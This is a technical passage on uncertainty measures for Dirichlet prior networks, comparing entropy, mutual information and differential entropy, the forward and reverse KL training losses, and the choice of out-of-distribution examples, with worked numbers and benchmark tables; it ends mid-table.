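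The digamma function $\psi$, the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$, appears because the average of $\ln \pi_c$ under a Dirichlet is $\psi(\alpha_c)-\psi(\alpha_0)$. The entropy depends on the average of $\pi_c \ln \pi_c$, and multiplying the density by $\pi_c$ gives $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$ times another Dirichlet density, with $\alpha_c$ raised by 1. For whole numbers $n > m$, the difference $\psi(n)-\psi(m)$ is $1/m + \dots + 1/(n-1)$, which can be worked out by hand. For the flat Dirichlet with three classes, the expected data uncertainty is $\psi(4)-\psi(2) = 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833$ nats.

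| | (100, 1, 1) | (34, 34, 34) | (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Sharp at a corner | Sharp at the centre | Flat |
| Maximum probability | 0.980 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Total entropy | 0.110 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Expected data uncertainty | 0.102 | 1.089 | 0.833 |
| Mutual information | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.265 |
| Differential entropy | −7.25 | −3.45 | −0.69 |

Total entropy is 1.099 nats for both the ambiguous familiar input and the unfamiliar one, so a threshold on it can't separate them, and a threshold on the maximum probability can't either. Mutual information is 27 times higher for the flat Dirichlet than for the one at the centre, and differential entropy is 2.76 nats higher. Malinin and Gales found the same pattern in an artificial problem with three overlapping clusters of points. The network's total entropy was high both where the clusters overlapped and far from all of them, while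 its differential entropy was high only outside the region with data.

Mutual information and differential entropy measure spread differently. The two sharp Dirichlets have the same precision and almost the same mutual information, but their differential entropies differ by 3.80 nats, which is more than the difference between the centre and flat shapes. Differential entropy therefore also reflects some data uncertainty, as Malinin and Gales acknowledge.

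Mutual information and differential entropy give conflicting results when the concentrations fall below 1. With concentrations (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), most of the mass lies close to the three corners. The mutual information is 0.844 nats, over three times that of the flat Dirichlet, but the differential entropy is −13.0, far below that of the confident prediction (100, 1, 1). This shape is therefore the most uncertain of the four by mutual information and the least uncertain by differential entropy. Differential entropy is highest for the flat Dirichlet, while mutual information is highest when all the mass is split equally among the corners. The choice of measure can matter in practice. On the noisy digits of the 2018 paper, differential entropy detected foreign characters with an AUROC of 99.8%, while mutual information reached only 22.3%, meaning that it tended to be higher for the digits than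 for the foreign characters.

### Whether entropy and mutual information are the right measures

The corner case is also central to the best-known criticism of these measures. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) listed properties that any measure of uncertainty about a second-order distribution should have. Among other things, they require the epistemic part to be highest for the flat distribution, to rise when the distribution spreads out around an unchanged mean, and to stay the same when the distribution moves without changing its spread.

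With two classes, mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit (0.69 nats) when half the distribution's mass is on certainty in one class and half is on certainty in the other. The flat distribution has a mutual information of only 0.28 bits and an expected data uncertainty of 0.72 bits. Wimmer and colleagues object that a learner who has narrowed the answer to two candidates knows more than a learner who knows nothing. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

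The flat distribution has large "data uncertainty" because most points of the simplex are themselves uncertain predictions, so their average entropy is high. By the formulas above, data uncertainty makes up 76% of the flat Dirichlet's total entropy with three classes and 84% with ten. Its mutual information stays below 0.43 nats for any number of classes, while its total entropy keeps growing as classes are added. A system that compares the two parts to choose its next action would therefore choose wrongly. Under the rule of Hoarau and colleagues, for example, an input with a flat Dirichlet would lead to a request for a new type of measurement rather than more labelled examples.

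Wimmer and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that mutual information can fail to rise when a distribution spreads out around its mean. Entropy is concave, so spreading the vectors out around a fixed mean lowers their average entropy, while the entropy of the mean stays the same. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it must rise. Their example doesn't test this property because it moves the mean from 0.7 to 0.5. Even there, mutual information rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the claim. The claim is true of total entropy, which depends only on the mean.

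No measure of epistemic uncertainty can both be highest for the flat distribution and always rise when a distribution is spread out without moving its mean. Suppose we draw a random point from the flat distribution, then pick a corner at random using that point's own class probabilities. The corner equals the point on average, so this step spreads the distribution without moving its mean, and it ends as an equal split between the corners. A measure that always rises under such spreading must therefore score that split above the flat distribution. The choice of measure depends on whether epistemic uncertainty means having no preference among the probability vectors, as differential entropy treats it, or having the plausible vectors far apart, as mutual information does. Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023) chose the second meaning in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, a follow-up that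 shares two authors with the original criticism. Under their revised list, epistemic uncertainty is highest for the equal split between the corners, and only total uncertainty has to be highest for the flat distribution.

The demand that the score stay the same when a distribution moves without changing shape is more debatable. Suppose two networks give one patient a 46% and a 54% probability of having a disease, and give another patient 1% and 9%. The gap is eight percentage points for both patients, but the mutual information is 0.003 nats for the first and 0.019 for the second. Wimmer and colleagues would want equal scores, but a doctor might reasonably consider a ninefold disagreement about a rare disease more serious.

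Wimmer and colleagues' last theoretical objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of data and epistemic uncertainty. Before any training, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If the two share a scale and a maximum, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero for data uncertainty, even when the labels are coin flips. They suggest that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true data uncertainty. The entropy formulas avoid a zero only because mutual information starts well below its maximum. The 0.833 nats of data uncertainty they give for a flat Dirichlet is an average over all possible class probabilities, and the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 1.099.

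They backed this up with experiments on images, using ensembles of ten networks and a Laplace approximation, which samples parameter settings from a bell curve around those of one trained network. As the training set grows from 1% of the data to all of it, an estimate of data uncertainty ought to rise towards a fixed level or at least stay there. In three of four cases it started high and fell. When they shrank the images to 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low. On shapes of an unfamiliar kind, the Laplace approximation put nearly all the extra uncertainty in the epistemic part, while the ensemble divided it between the two parts. These results therefore show flaws in the learners as well as in the measures, and none of the networks was a prior network.

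In small ensembles, mutual information stays low when the members disagree but each of them is unsure, a further weakness described in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). For example, three networks that output (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) each favour a different class, but the mutual information is 0.010 nats, the same as for the sharp Dirichlet at the centre.

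### Alternatives to the entropy split

Sale and colleagues propose measuring how far one would have to move a distribution's mass to remove each kind of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the distance to the nearest distribution with all its mass on one vector $q$:

$$\mathrm{EU} = \tfrac{1}{2}\min_q \mathrm{E}\Big[\sum_c |\pi_c - q_c|\Big]$$

Total uncertainty is 1 minus the largest mean probability, and data uncertainty is 1 minus the average of the largest probability. They prove that these measures satisfy the requirements on their revised list. For a Dirichlet, total uncertainty has an exact formula, while the other two measures need simple numerical methods.

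*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With variance as the measure, the split for one class is

$$m_c(1-m_c) = \mathrm{E}[\pi_c(1-\pi_c)] + \mathrm{Var}[\pi_c]$$

where the variance on the right is the epistemic part. For a Dirichlet its share of the total is exactly $1/(\alpha_0+1)$.

Sale and colleagues also discuss a measure by Schweighofer and colleagues, the expected KL divergence between two vectors drawn independently from the distribution. For a Dirichlet, the formulas above reduce it to $(K-1)/\alpha_0$, so it depends only on the number of classes and the precision. In the example, it is 0.020 for both sharp Dirichlets and 0.667 for the flat one. Sale and colleagues object that the measure has no upper limit, which makes its values hard to interpret.

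The table applies each method to the flat Dirichlet with three classes:

| Method | Total | Data part | Epistemic part | Highest possible epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 | 1.099 |
| Variance, summed over classes | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Distance | 0.667 | 0.389 | 0.296 | 0.667 |
| Pairs of vectors | 1.500 | 0.833 | 0.667 | No limit |

None of these methods gives the flat distribution its highest epistemic score, and all of them still report substantial data uncertainty for it. With ten classes, 91% of the total uncertainty counts as data uncertainty under the variance method, which is worse than the 84% under entropy. The alternatives fix other faults, but they all still make complete ignorance look like noisy data.

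Variance also has a drawback of its own. It can't exceed $m_c(1-m_c)$, so a class with an average probability of 1% has a variance of at most about 0.01, however strongly the networks disagree about it. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide by the mean to correct for this, and score each class as

$$C_c = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\pi_c]}{2m_c}$$

These scores add up to roughly the mutual information. For the flat Dirichlet, the sum is 0.250 and the exact mutual information is 0.265. For (100, 1, 1), 99% of the sum comes from the two unlikely classes, which is useful if one of them is a dangerous disease. The drawback is that the score changes when a distribution moves, but Toure and Stephens defend this on the grounds that it keeps rare classes visible. They also found that the method used to obtain the spread of predictions mattered at least as much as the measure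 applied to it.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, explain why this trade-off keeps coming up. Entropy and variance measures follow from the same identity but use different penalties for wrong predictions. Using the negative logarithm of the true outcome's probability as the penalty gives total entropy and mutual information, and using squared error gives the variance split. They prove that within this family only quadratic measures, such as variance, ignore where a distribution lies. Requiring epistemic uncertainty to stay constant under a shift therefore amounts to choosing a quadratic penalty, which can be a poor choice when small probabilities matter.

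The entropy split is still used despite this criticism. *probly* (2026) describes it as standard practice, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) keeps mutual information for its wide use, conceptual foundation and practical success, while acknowledging its drawbacks. This is defensible when the score only has to rank inputs, because 0.265 is well above 0.010 whatever the maximum is. Reading the two parts as amounts, or acting on which one is larger, is much less defensible.

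### What a Dirichlet cannot express

A Dirichlet can't represent some beliefs, whatever measure is used. If all its concentration parameters are above 1, its density has exactly one peak. If some are below 1, the density can pile up at several corners or sides of the simplex, but it can never have two separate peaks inside it.

Suppose five networks give a picture probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox, and five others give it (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The mean is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). A Dirichlet with this mean and the same variance for the cat's probability has concentrations of about (0.46, 0.46, 0.10). All of these are below 1, so most of its density lies near the corners, as if each network had given one class a probability close to 1. Under this Dirichlet, the fox's probability has a standard deviation of 0.21, although all ten networks gave it exactly 0.1. A Dirichlet has a single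 precision for all its classes, so it can't keep the fox's probability fixed while the other two vary.

The Dirichlet also makes the probabilities of any two classes negatively correlated, with covariance $-m_i m_j/(\alpha_0+1)$. Suppose the probability that a blurred shape is an animal rather than a lorry is uncertain, but cat and dog are known to be equally likely if it is an animal. The probabilities of cat and dog should then rise and fall together, which a Dirichlet cannot represent.

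The more flexible families that Malinin and Gales mention would allow such beliefs. A mixture of Dirichlets can have several peaks, and it still has an exact formula for mutual information, though not for differential entropy. A logistic-normal distribution draws the logits from a multivariate normal distribution and applies the softmax. This lets the probabilities of two classes rise together, but even the distribution's mean has no exact formula. A network that only has to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones may not need either family. The limits of the Dirichlet matter more when a single network has to reproduce the disagreements among an ensemble's members.

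## Training targets and loss functions

A prior network has to output a distribution over class-probability vectors, but each training image comes with only a single label. Single labels are enough to teach an ordinary classifier the right probability vector. For example, if annotators label half of a set of similar smudged digits 1 and the other half 7, the average cross-entropy over the set is lowest when the network gives each of the two digits a probability of 0.5. But the labels don't show how narrow the distribution around that vector should be, so the network's designers have to choose the spread themselves. Malinin (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning with application to Spoken Language Assessment*, a doctoral thesis with the fullest derivation of the method, calls this lack of information the primary difficulty in choosing a loss function.

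### A target set by hand

For an image with label $c$, Malinin and Gales use a target Dirichlet with concentrations

$$t^{(c)}_k = \begin{cases}\beta + 1 & \text{if } k = c\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The target strength $\beta$ is set by hand, typically to 100 or 1,000. With three classes and $\beta = 99$, the target for an image labelled 1 is the Dirichlet (100, 1, 1), which peaks sharply at one corner of the simplex. For unfamiliar images $\beta$ is 0, which gives the flat Dirichlet (1, 1, 1).

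Malinin interprets the target as the posterior after starting with a flat Dirichlet prior and observing the class $\beta$ times, so a single label counts as $\beta$ observations. He suggests using a lower $\beta$ for classes with few examples, which would let designers manually add uncertainty that the standard target omits.

Because the target assigns a value of 1 to each of the other classes, the highest probability it gives any class is $(\beta+1)/(\beta+K)$, which falls as the number of classes $K$ grows. With $\beta = 100$, this is 92% for ten classes, 50% for a hundred and 34% for two hundred. Malinin and Gales used $\beta = 100$ for datasets of all three sizes. A network that matched its targets perfectly on the 200-class dataset would therefore give the correct class a probability of only 34%, even on the clearest images. It would still choose the right class, but its probabilities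 could not be read as chances of being correct.

In the 2018 paper, Malinin and Gales instead fixed the target's precision, at 1,000 for handwritten digits and 100 for CIFAR-10, and gave each wrong class a small share $\epsilon$ of the mean. The two descriptions give the same target when the precision is $\beta + K$ and $\epsilon$ is $1/(\beta+K)$. They needed a nonzero share because a target with all its probability on one class is an infinitely thin spike, which makes the loss hard to minimise.

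The full loss has one part for each kind of input:

$$L = \mathrm{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\text{mismatch with } \mathrm{Dir}(t^{(y)})\big] + \gamma\, \mathrm{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}\big[\text{mismatch with } \mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the label and $\gamma$ is the weight on the unfamiliar examples, which can be synthetic or come from another dataset. The 2018 paper used a weight of 1, and a reviewer of Malinin and Gales's submission complained that they did not justify it. The direction of the KL divergence, which measures the mismatch, turned out to matter more. Malinin and Gales used one direction in 2018 and the other in 2019.

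### Why the 2018 loss fails on ambiguous inputs

The 2018 loss is the forward KL divergence, from the target to the network's output $q$. To see its effect on ambiguous inputs, we average it over the labels that similar inputs receive. Let $p_c$ be the share of them with label $c$. In each divergence, only the term $-\int \mathrm{Dir}(\pi \mid t^{(c)}) \ln q(\pi)\, d\pi$ depends on the network. The target enters this term linearly, so averaging the losses has the same effect as averaging the targets:

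$$\sum_c p_c\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(t^{(c)}) \,\|\, q\big) = \mathrm{KL}\Big(\sum_c p_c\, \mathrm{Dir}(t^{(c)}) \,\Big\|\, q\Big) + \text{constant}$$

The target is therefore a mixture of Dirichlets with a peak in the corner of every class that appears among the labels. If only one label appears, the mixture has one peak, which causes no problem. If three appear equally often, it has three peaks and almost no density at the centre, where the peak should be. The forward divergence becomes very large if $q$ has almost no density where the target has a lot, so $q$ has to cover all three corners, which a single Dirichlet can do only with concentrations below 1.

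Ulmer and colleagues, who also derive the mixture, report its effect on the network only as a claim. It can be checked by calculation. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to each $\alpha_k$ to zero gives

$$\psi(\alpha_k) - \psi(\alpha_0) = \sum_c p_c \big[\psi(t^{(c)}_k) - \psi(\beta + K)\big]$$

The left side is the average of $\ln \pi_k$ under the network's Dirichlet, and the right side is its average under the mixture. For three equally likely classes and $\beta = 99$, the average of $\ln \pi_k$ is −0.02 under the target for class $k$ and −5.20 under each of the other two targets, so the mixture's average is −3.47. The symmetric Dirichlet with the same average has concentrations of about 0.22 each, which gives it a precision of 0.66, compared with 102 for each target.

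The mutual information of this Dirichlet is 0.66 nats, compared with 0.265 for the flat one. By this measure, a familiar but noisy input appears less familiar than an input the network was trained to treat as completely unfamiliar.

The loss also distorts the mean. Suppose the classes are the digits 1, 4 and 7, and annotators label half of the smudges 1 and half 7. The concentrations that minimize the forward loss are about (0.28, 0.17, 0.28). The mean then gives the digit 4 a probability of 23%, even though no annotator chose it.

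### Reversing the divergence

In 2019, Malinin and Gales swapped the two arguments, so that the loss measures the divergence from the network's output to the target. The average over labels is now

$$\sum_c p_c\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(t^{(c)})\big) = \mathrm{E}_q\Big[\ln q(\pi) - \sum_c p_c \ln \mathrm{Dir}(\pi \mid t^{(c)})\Big]$$

The targets enter through their logarithms, and a weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a weighted product. A Dirichlet density is a product of powers of the $\pi_k$, so multiplying several of them only averages the exponents. The result, apart from a constant, is another Dirichlet, with concentrations

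$$\bar t_k = \sum_c p_c\, t^{(c)}_k = 1 + \beta p_k$$

For three equally likely classes and $\beta = 99$, the averaged target has concentration parameters (34, 34, 34). The product of the three target densities peaks at the centre because a vector near one corner has a far lower density under the other two targets than the centre does. The network can match the averaged target exactly, and the precision stays at $\beta + K = 102$ however the labels are split among the classes.

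The table compares the two losses for several divisions of the labels, again with $\beta = 99$. It assumes that the network reaches the minimum of each loss.

| Label shares | Entropy of the labels | Forward: concentrations | Forward: data uncertainty | Forward: mutual information | Reverse: concentrations | Reverse: data uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | (100, 1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.01 | (100, 1, 1) | 0.10 |
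| (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | 0.06 | (10.4, 0.37, 0.37) | 0.23 | 0.06 | (99.0, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.14 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.39 | (1.01, 0.21, 0.21) | 0.45 | 0.36 | (90.1, 5.95, 5.95) | 0.43 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.69 | (0.28, 0.17, 0.28) | 0.45 | 0.62 | (50.5, 1, 50.5) | 0.73 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1.10 | (0.22, 0.22, 0.22) | 0.44 | 0.66 | (34, 34, 34) | 1.09 |

With the reverse loss, the mutual information is about 0.01 nats in every row, and the data uncertainty follows the entropy of the labels. The forward loss performs badly even when the labels are far from evenly split. If 1% of the labels disagree, the precision falls from 102 to about 11, and if 10% disagree, the mutual information is higher than that of the flat Dirichlet.

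The reverse loss also has a close relation to ordinary training. Written out, the part for familiar inputs is

$$\beta \sum_c p_c\big[\psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_c)\big] - H[q] + \text{constant}$$

where $H[q]$ is the differential entropy. For large concentrations, $\psi(x)$ is close to $\ln x$, so the sum is close to the cross-entropy that ordinary classifiers minimise. The sum on its own would push the precision up without limit. Subtracting the differential entropy penalises a peak that is too sharp, and the two terms balance at a precision of $\beta + K$. For unfamiliar inputs the first term vanishes, and training simply maximises the differential entropy.

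Dividing the loss by $\beta$ turns it into the average of $-\ln \pi_y$ under the network's Dirichlet plus $1/\beta$ times the divergence from the flat Dirichlet. This has the form of the standard objective in approximate Bayesian inference, which rewards fitting the data and penalises distance from a prior. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) makes the same observation about networks that predict numbers instead of classes, where the forward divergence would also misestimate data uncertainty. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives its loss as a divergence to a tempered posterior, in which the data count for more or less than they would under Bayes' rule. The Bayesian form doesn't justify the size of $\beta$, though, because Bayes' rule applied to one label and a flat prior gives Dirichlet parameters of (2, 1, 1), not (100, 1, 1).

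The loss also averages concentrations for inputs that could belong to either training set. Suppose an image of a clear 1 lies where familiar and unfamiliar examples are equally common. With $\gamma = 1$, the network's target is (50.5, 1, 1), the average of (100, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). With $\gamma = 10$, the target is (10, 1, 1). The weight $\gamma$ therefore determines how sharp the output is near the edge of the familiar region.

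Malinin and Gales stress that the forward divergence is a sensible loss if the correct distribution for each input is available, or samples from it, such as the predictions of an ensemble. The problem comes from using a peak at one corner of the simplex as the target when the correct distribution has not been observed.

### Three overlapping clusters

Both papers tested their losses on an artificial problem with a known right answer. The data are points on a plane, drawn from three round clusters, one per class, whose centres are equally far apart. With a standard deviation of 1, the clusters barely overlap, and the true labels have an average entropy of 0.002 nats. With a standard deviation of 4, they overlap heavily, and the average entropy is 0.706 nats out of a possible 1.099.

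In 2018, Malinin and Gales used the forward loss to train a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. Differential entropy identified the region without data, as they had hoped, but they did not plot mutual information, so the fault could not show up in their test.

In a 2019 experiment, Malinin and Gales used the overlapping clusters again, with $\beta = 100$ and unfamiliar points in a thin shell around the data. With the forward loss, estimated data uncertainty was uniform across the familiar region, though the true value varies a great deal there, and mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the data. With the reverse loss, estimated data uncertainty was highest where the clusters overlap, and mutual information was low inside the familiar region and high outside it.

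The derivation explains both faults in the table. The forward loss gives nearly the same data uncertainty (0.45, 0.45 and 0.44 nats) for three inputs whose label entropies are 0.39, 0.69 and 1.10 nats. It also gives them mutual information between 0.36 and 0.66 nats, which is higher than the 0.265 nats of the flat target for out-of-distribution inputs.

The calculation also explains an odd result in Malinin's thesis, which repeats the test on the well-separated clusters. With the forward loss, the estimated data uncertainty was lower at the point where all three classes meet than along the lines where only two do. The calculation gives 0.44 nats at the point and 0.45 along the lines, and the value at the point is also lower with the $\beta$ of 1,000 that the thesis used.

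Malinin and Gales report equal weights for the two parts of the loss, but Malinin writes in his thesis that he had to weight the unfamiliar points ten times as heavily when using the reverse divergence. He also cautions that these are toy problems for which one can generate ideal unfamiliar examples.

### The noisy digits

The 2018 paper's test on noisy digits shows the same fault on images. There, Malinin and Gales trained the prior network with the forward loss, a target precision of 1,000 and no additional loss term. Each cell gives the AUROC for separating the digits from foreign characters, first without noise and then with it.

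| | Total entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.8 → 58.4 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 98.8 → 58.4 | 99.3 → 79.1 | – |
| Prior network | 100.0 → 51.8 | 99.5 → 22.3 | 100.0 → 99.8 |

A cell is empty where the measure doesn't exist for that method. An ordinary network has no spread of predictions to measure, and differential entropy requires a density, which a handful of dropout predictions doesn't provide.

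Malinin and Gales noted in 2018 that entropy and mutual information failed, but the derivation that explains the failure came a year later. An AUROC of 22.3% is well below chance, which means the score usually ranked the two groups in the wrong order. This would be expected if the forward loss gave the noisy digits concentrations far below 1. With ten classes, the flat Dirichlet has a mutual information of 0.37 nats, and a Dirichlet with its mass in the corners can easily exceed that. Total entropy is high for both groups, so its AUROC drops to near chance.

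Differential entropy still works because it falls when the mass moves into the corners. In the three-class example, it falls from −0.69 for the flat Dirichlet to −4.16 for the one with concentrations of 0.22. The Dirichlets predicted for the noisy digits had the wrong shape, but differential entropy still ranked the digits as more familiar than the foreign characters. The paper doesn't give the concentrations, so this explanation is inferred from the scores, though it fits all three.

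The best measure of how unfamiliar an input is therefore depends on the training loss. Malinin and Gales concluded from the clusters that differential entropy tracks unfamiliarity under the forward loss, but behaves more like a measure of total uncertainty under the reverse loss. Mutual information is the better indicator under the reverse loss.

### Error rates

A prior network also has to classify correctly. In 2019, Malinin and Gales trained five networks of each kind, from different random starting parameters, on five image datasets. They used the same targets for both losses and no other loss terms. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of objects, and TinyImageNet has 200. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method misclassified.

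| Dataset | Ordinary network | Prior network, forward | Prior network, reverse | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVHN | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4 | not reported | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 41.7 | not reported | 40.3 | 36.9 |

On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the forward loss had nearly twice the error rate of an ordinary network, while those trained with the reverse loss had a slightly lower error rate. The differences are large compared with the variation between runs, which was at most 0.4 percentage points either way on CIFAR-10. Malinin obtained the same averages over ten runs on the first three datasets.

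The mixture argument explains only part of this result. The digamma function always increases, so by the equation for the forward optimum, the class with the most common label still gets the largest concentration. A network that reached the minimum would therefore choose the same class under either loss. CIFAR-10 also has few ambiguous images, as Malinin and Gales say. However, the forward loss does shrink the top class's lead, from 90% against 5% to 70% against 15% in the earlier table, and a network with limited data will misclassify more images when the lead is small.

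A second explanation is the form of the losses. The reverse loss contains the ordinary cross-entropy, multiplied by $\beta$, so it trains the classifier in nearly the usual way. Malinin points out that the forward loss contains the cross-entropy with its arguments swapped. In 2018, Malinin and Gales added ordinary cross-entropy to the forward loss on CIFAR-10 and got an error rate of 8.5%, against 8.0% for an ordinary network. This suggests that much of the increase in error under the forward loss alone came from the missing ordinary cross-entropy, although the two experiments also differed in the length of training.

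The prior networks' small advantage over an ordinary network may come partly from extra training data. On CIFAR-10 they also trained on CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar examples, and Malinin thinks such images can act as a regularizer. This can't be the whole explanation, because on TinyImageNet the prior network used no unfamiliar examples and still made fewer errors than the ordinary network, 40.3% against 41.7%. The ensemble had the lowest error rate, or tied for it, on every dataset.

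### Many classes and a fixed target strength

*Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2020) pointed out that the reverse loss also has a weakness. For an ambiguous input, the loss divides $\beta$ among the overlapping classes, so each gets a smaller concentration and the Dirichlet is flatter than for a clear input. The paper compares Dirichlets with concentrations (34, 34, 34) and (0.01, 0.01, 101.98), which have the same precision. The mutual information is 0.0097 nats for the first and 0.0008 for the second, and the differential entropies are −3.45 and −199.1.

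This matters little for mutual information with three classes, since 0.0097 is still far below the flat Dirichlet's 0.265, but it matters more with many classes. If $\beta$ is 100 and an image could equally well belong to any of 100 classes, each concentration is only 2. Nandy and colleagues give a mutual information of 0.23 nats for such a 100-class case, compared with 0.42 for the flat Dirichlet. Few real images are ambiguous among 100 classes, and a larger $\beta$ would widen the gap again, but Malinin and Gales used $\beta = 100$ for CIFAR-100.

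Nandy and colleagues also found that trained networks gave lower precision to images they misclassified. This doesn't follow from the averaged target, whose precision is the same however the labels are divided among the classes. One possible reason is that hard images resemble the unfamiliar examples, so the network averages the targets for familiar and unfamiliar examples, as it does at the edge of the familiar region.

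They change the target for unfamiliar inputs from a flat Dirichlet to one with its mass in the corners. They found that putting concentrations below 1 into the reverse loss to get this target led to uncontrolled values. In theory the loss is lowest when the network matches the target exactly, so the problem must lie in the optimisation. They instead train the mean with ordinary cross-entropy and add a separate term for the spread, the average over classes of $1/(1+e^{-z_c})$, where $z_c$ is the logit. Training pushes this average up for familiar inputs and down for unfamiliar ones. Because each part of the average lies between 0 and 1, the term has little further effect once the logits are around 5 or −5, and the cross-entropy then dominates.

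A logit of −5 corresponds to a concentration of 0.007. An unfamiliar input with that concentration for all three classes has a mutual information of 1.08 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10, so an ambiguous familiar input can hardly be mistaken for it. This Dirichlet is an extreme version of the shape that the forward loss accidentally produced for ambiguous inputs. A system trained this way has to use mutual information, because the differential entropy of this Dirichlet is about −284, which would make the unfamiliar input appear more certain than a clear familiar one with a target of (100, 1, 1).

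## The choice of unfamiliar training examples

Both losses in the previous section need examples of unfamiliar inputs, on which the network learns to output a flat Dirichlet. Unlike familiar inputs, such as the digits on a country's envelopes, unfamiliar inputs have no definite distribution, because they include anything that isn't a digit, such as Hebrew letters, coffee stains and photographs of shoes. Malinin and Gales acknowledged in 2018 that the true out-of-distribution distribution is unknown and that no samples from it are available, so they trained on a substitute. A poor substitute can make a prior network perform much worse than an ensemble.

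### What the examples have to achieve

The method makes three assumptions. The chosen examples must represent every kind of input the network should treat as unfamiliar. The network must generalise from them, so that it treats any input unlike the training data as unfamiliar, not only inputs that resemble the examples. And the boundary it draws between the training data and the examples must be the one that matters in use.

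The loss doesn't guarantee any of this. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of the familiar and unfamiliar training examples at an input $x$. The reverse loss averages concentrations, so the ideal precision is

$$\alpha_0(x) = K + \beta\, \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \gamma\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

With three classes and $\beta = 99$, this is 102 for an input that occurs only among the familiar examples and 3 for one that occurs only among the unfamiliar ones. When $\gamma$ is 1, the fraction is the probability of "familiar" that an ideal two-class classifier would output after training on equal numbers of examples from each set. The precision of a perfectly trained prior network therefore contains the same information as the output of that much simpler classifier.

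If the unfamiliar examples are pictures of clothing, neither set contains the vav, and the fraction is 0/0. The loss then doesn't constrain the output for the vav, which depends entirely on how the network extrapolates. Adding foreign letters to the unfamiliar set would help with most of them, but not necessarily with plain vertical strokes. If these strokes make up 10% of the digits and 0.1% of the letters, the fraction for such a stroke is 0.99, so the ideal network classifies it as a digit with a precision of 101.

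The boundary also depends on the proportions the designers chose. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs equal weight in the loss, as if they were equally common, but a sorting machine might receive one foreign letter for every 10,000 digits.

### Noise, generated images and other datasets

Random noise is the simplest source of unfamiliar examples, but a network can easily tell it from any real picture because neighbouring pixels in noise are unrelated. The network can achieve a low loss just by checking for smooth patches, and it would then treat a Hebrew letter as familiar.

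Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tried to generate images at the edge of the training data. Examples there constrain the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs more tightly than distant ones do. The researchers trained an image generator together with an ordinary classifier. The classifier learns to assign equal probabilities to all classes for the generated images, and the generator learns to produce images that get this response but still resemble the training data.

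For MNIST, Malinin and Gales used a simpler generator, factor analysis, which describes each digit as a weighted sum of 50 basic patterns, with weights drawn from a normal distribution. Increasing the variance of the weights produces distorted digits near the edge of the real ones. For photograph classifiers, they used other datasets as the unfamiliar examples and left generating suitable images to later work. Nandy and colleagues also chose real datasets, which they considered more practical and effective than artificial images. Other options are to use deliberately altered copies of the training images, or to avoid the choice with a density-based method such as Posterior Networks, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* lists as needing no OOD samples.

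The table shows the unfamiliar training examples used in the three main papers on prior networks. A dash means the paper didn't train a prior network on that dataset.

| Familiar dataset | Malinin and Gales, 2018 | Malinin and Gales, 2019 | Nandy and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Factor analysis | None | – |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 |
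| CIFAR-100 | – | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| TinyImageNet | – | None | 25,000 ImageNet pictures |

### Detection results from 2018 and 2019

In 2018, Malinin and Gales compared a prior network trained on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network and with Monte Carlo dropout. They tested all three on house numbers (SVHN), photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches (LSUN), TinyImageNet, and held-out images from CIFAR-100. The prior network's unfamiliar training examples also came from CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

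| Unfamiliar test set | Ordinary network, entropy | Dropout, entropy | Dropout, mutual information | Prior network, differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 90.8 | 90.6 | 83.7 | 98.5 |
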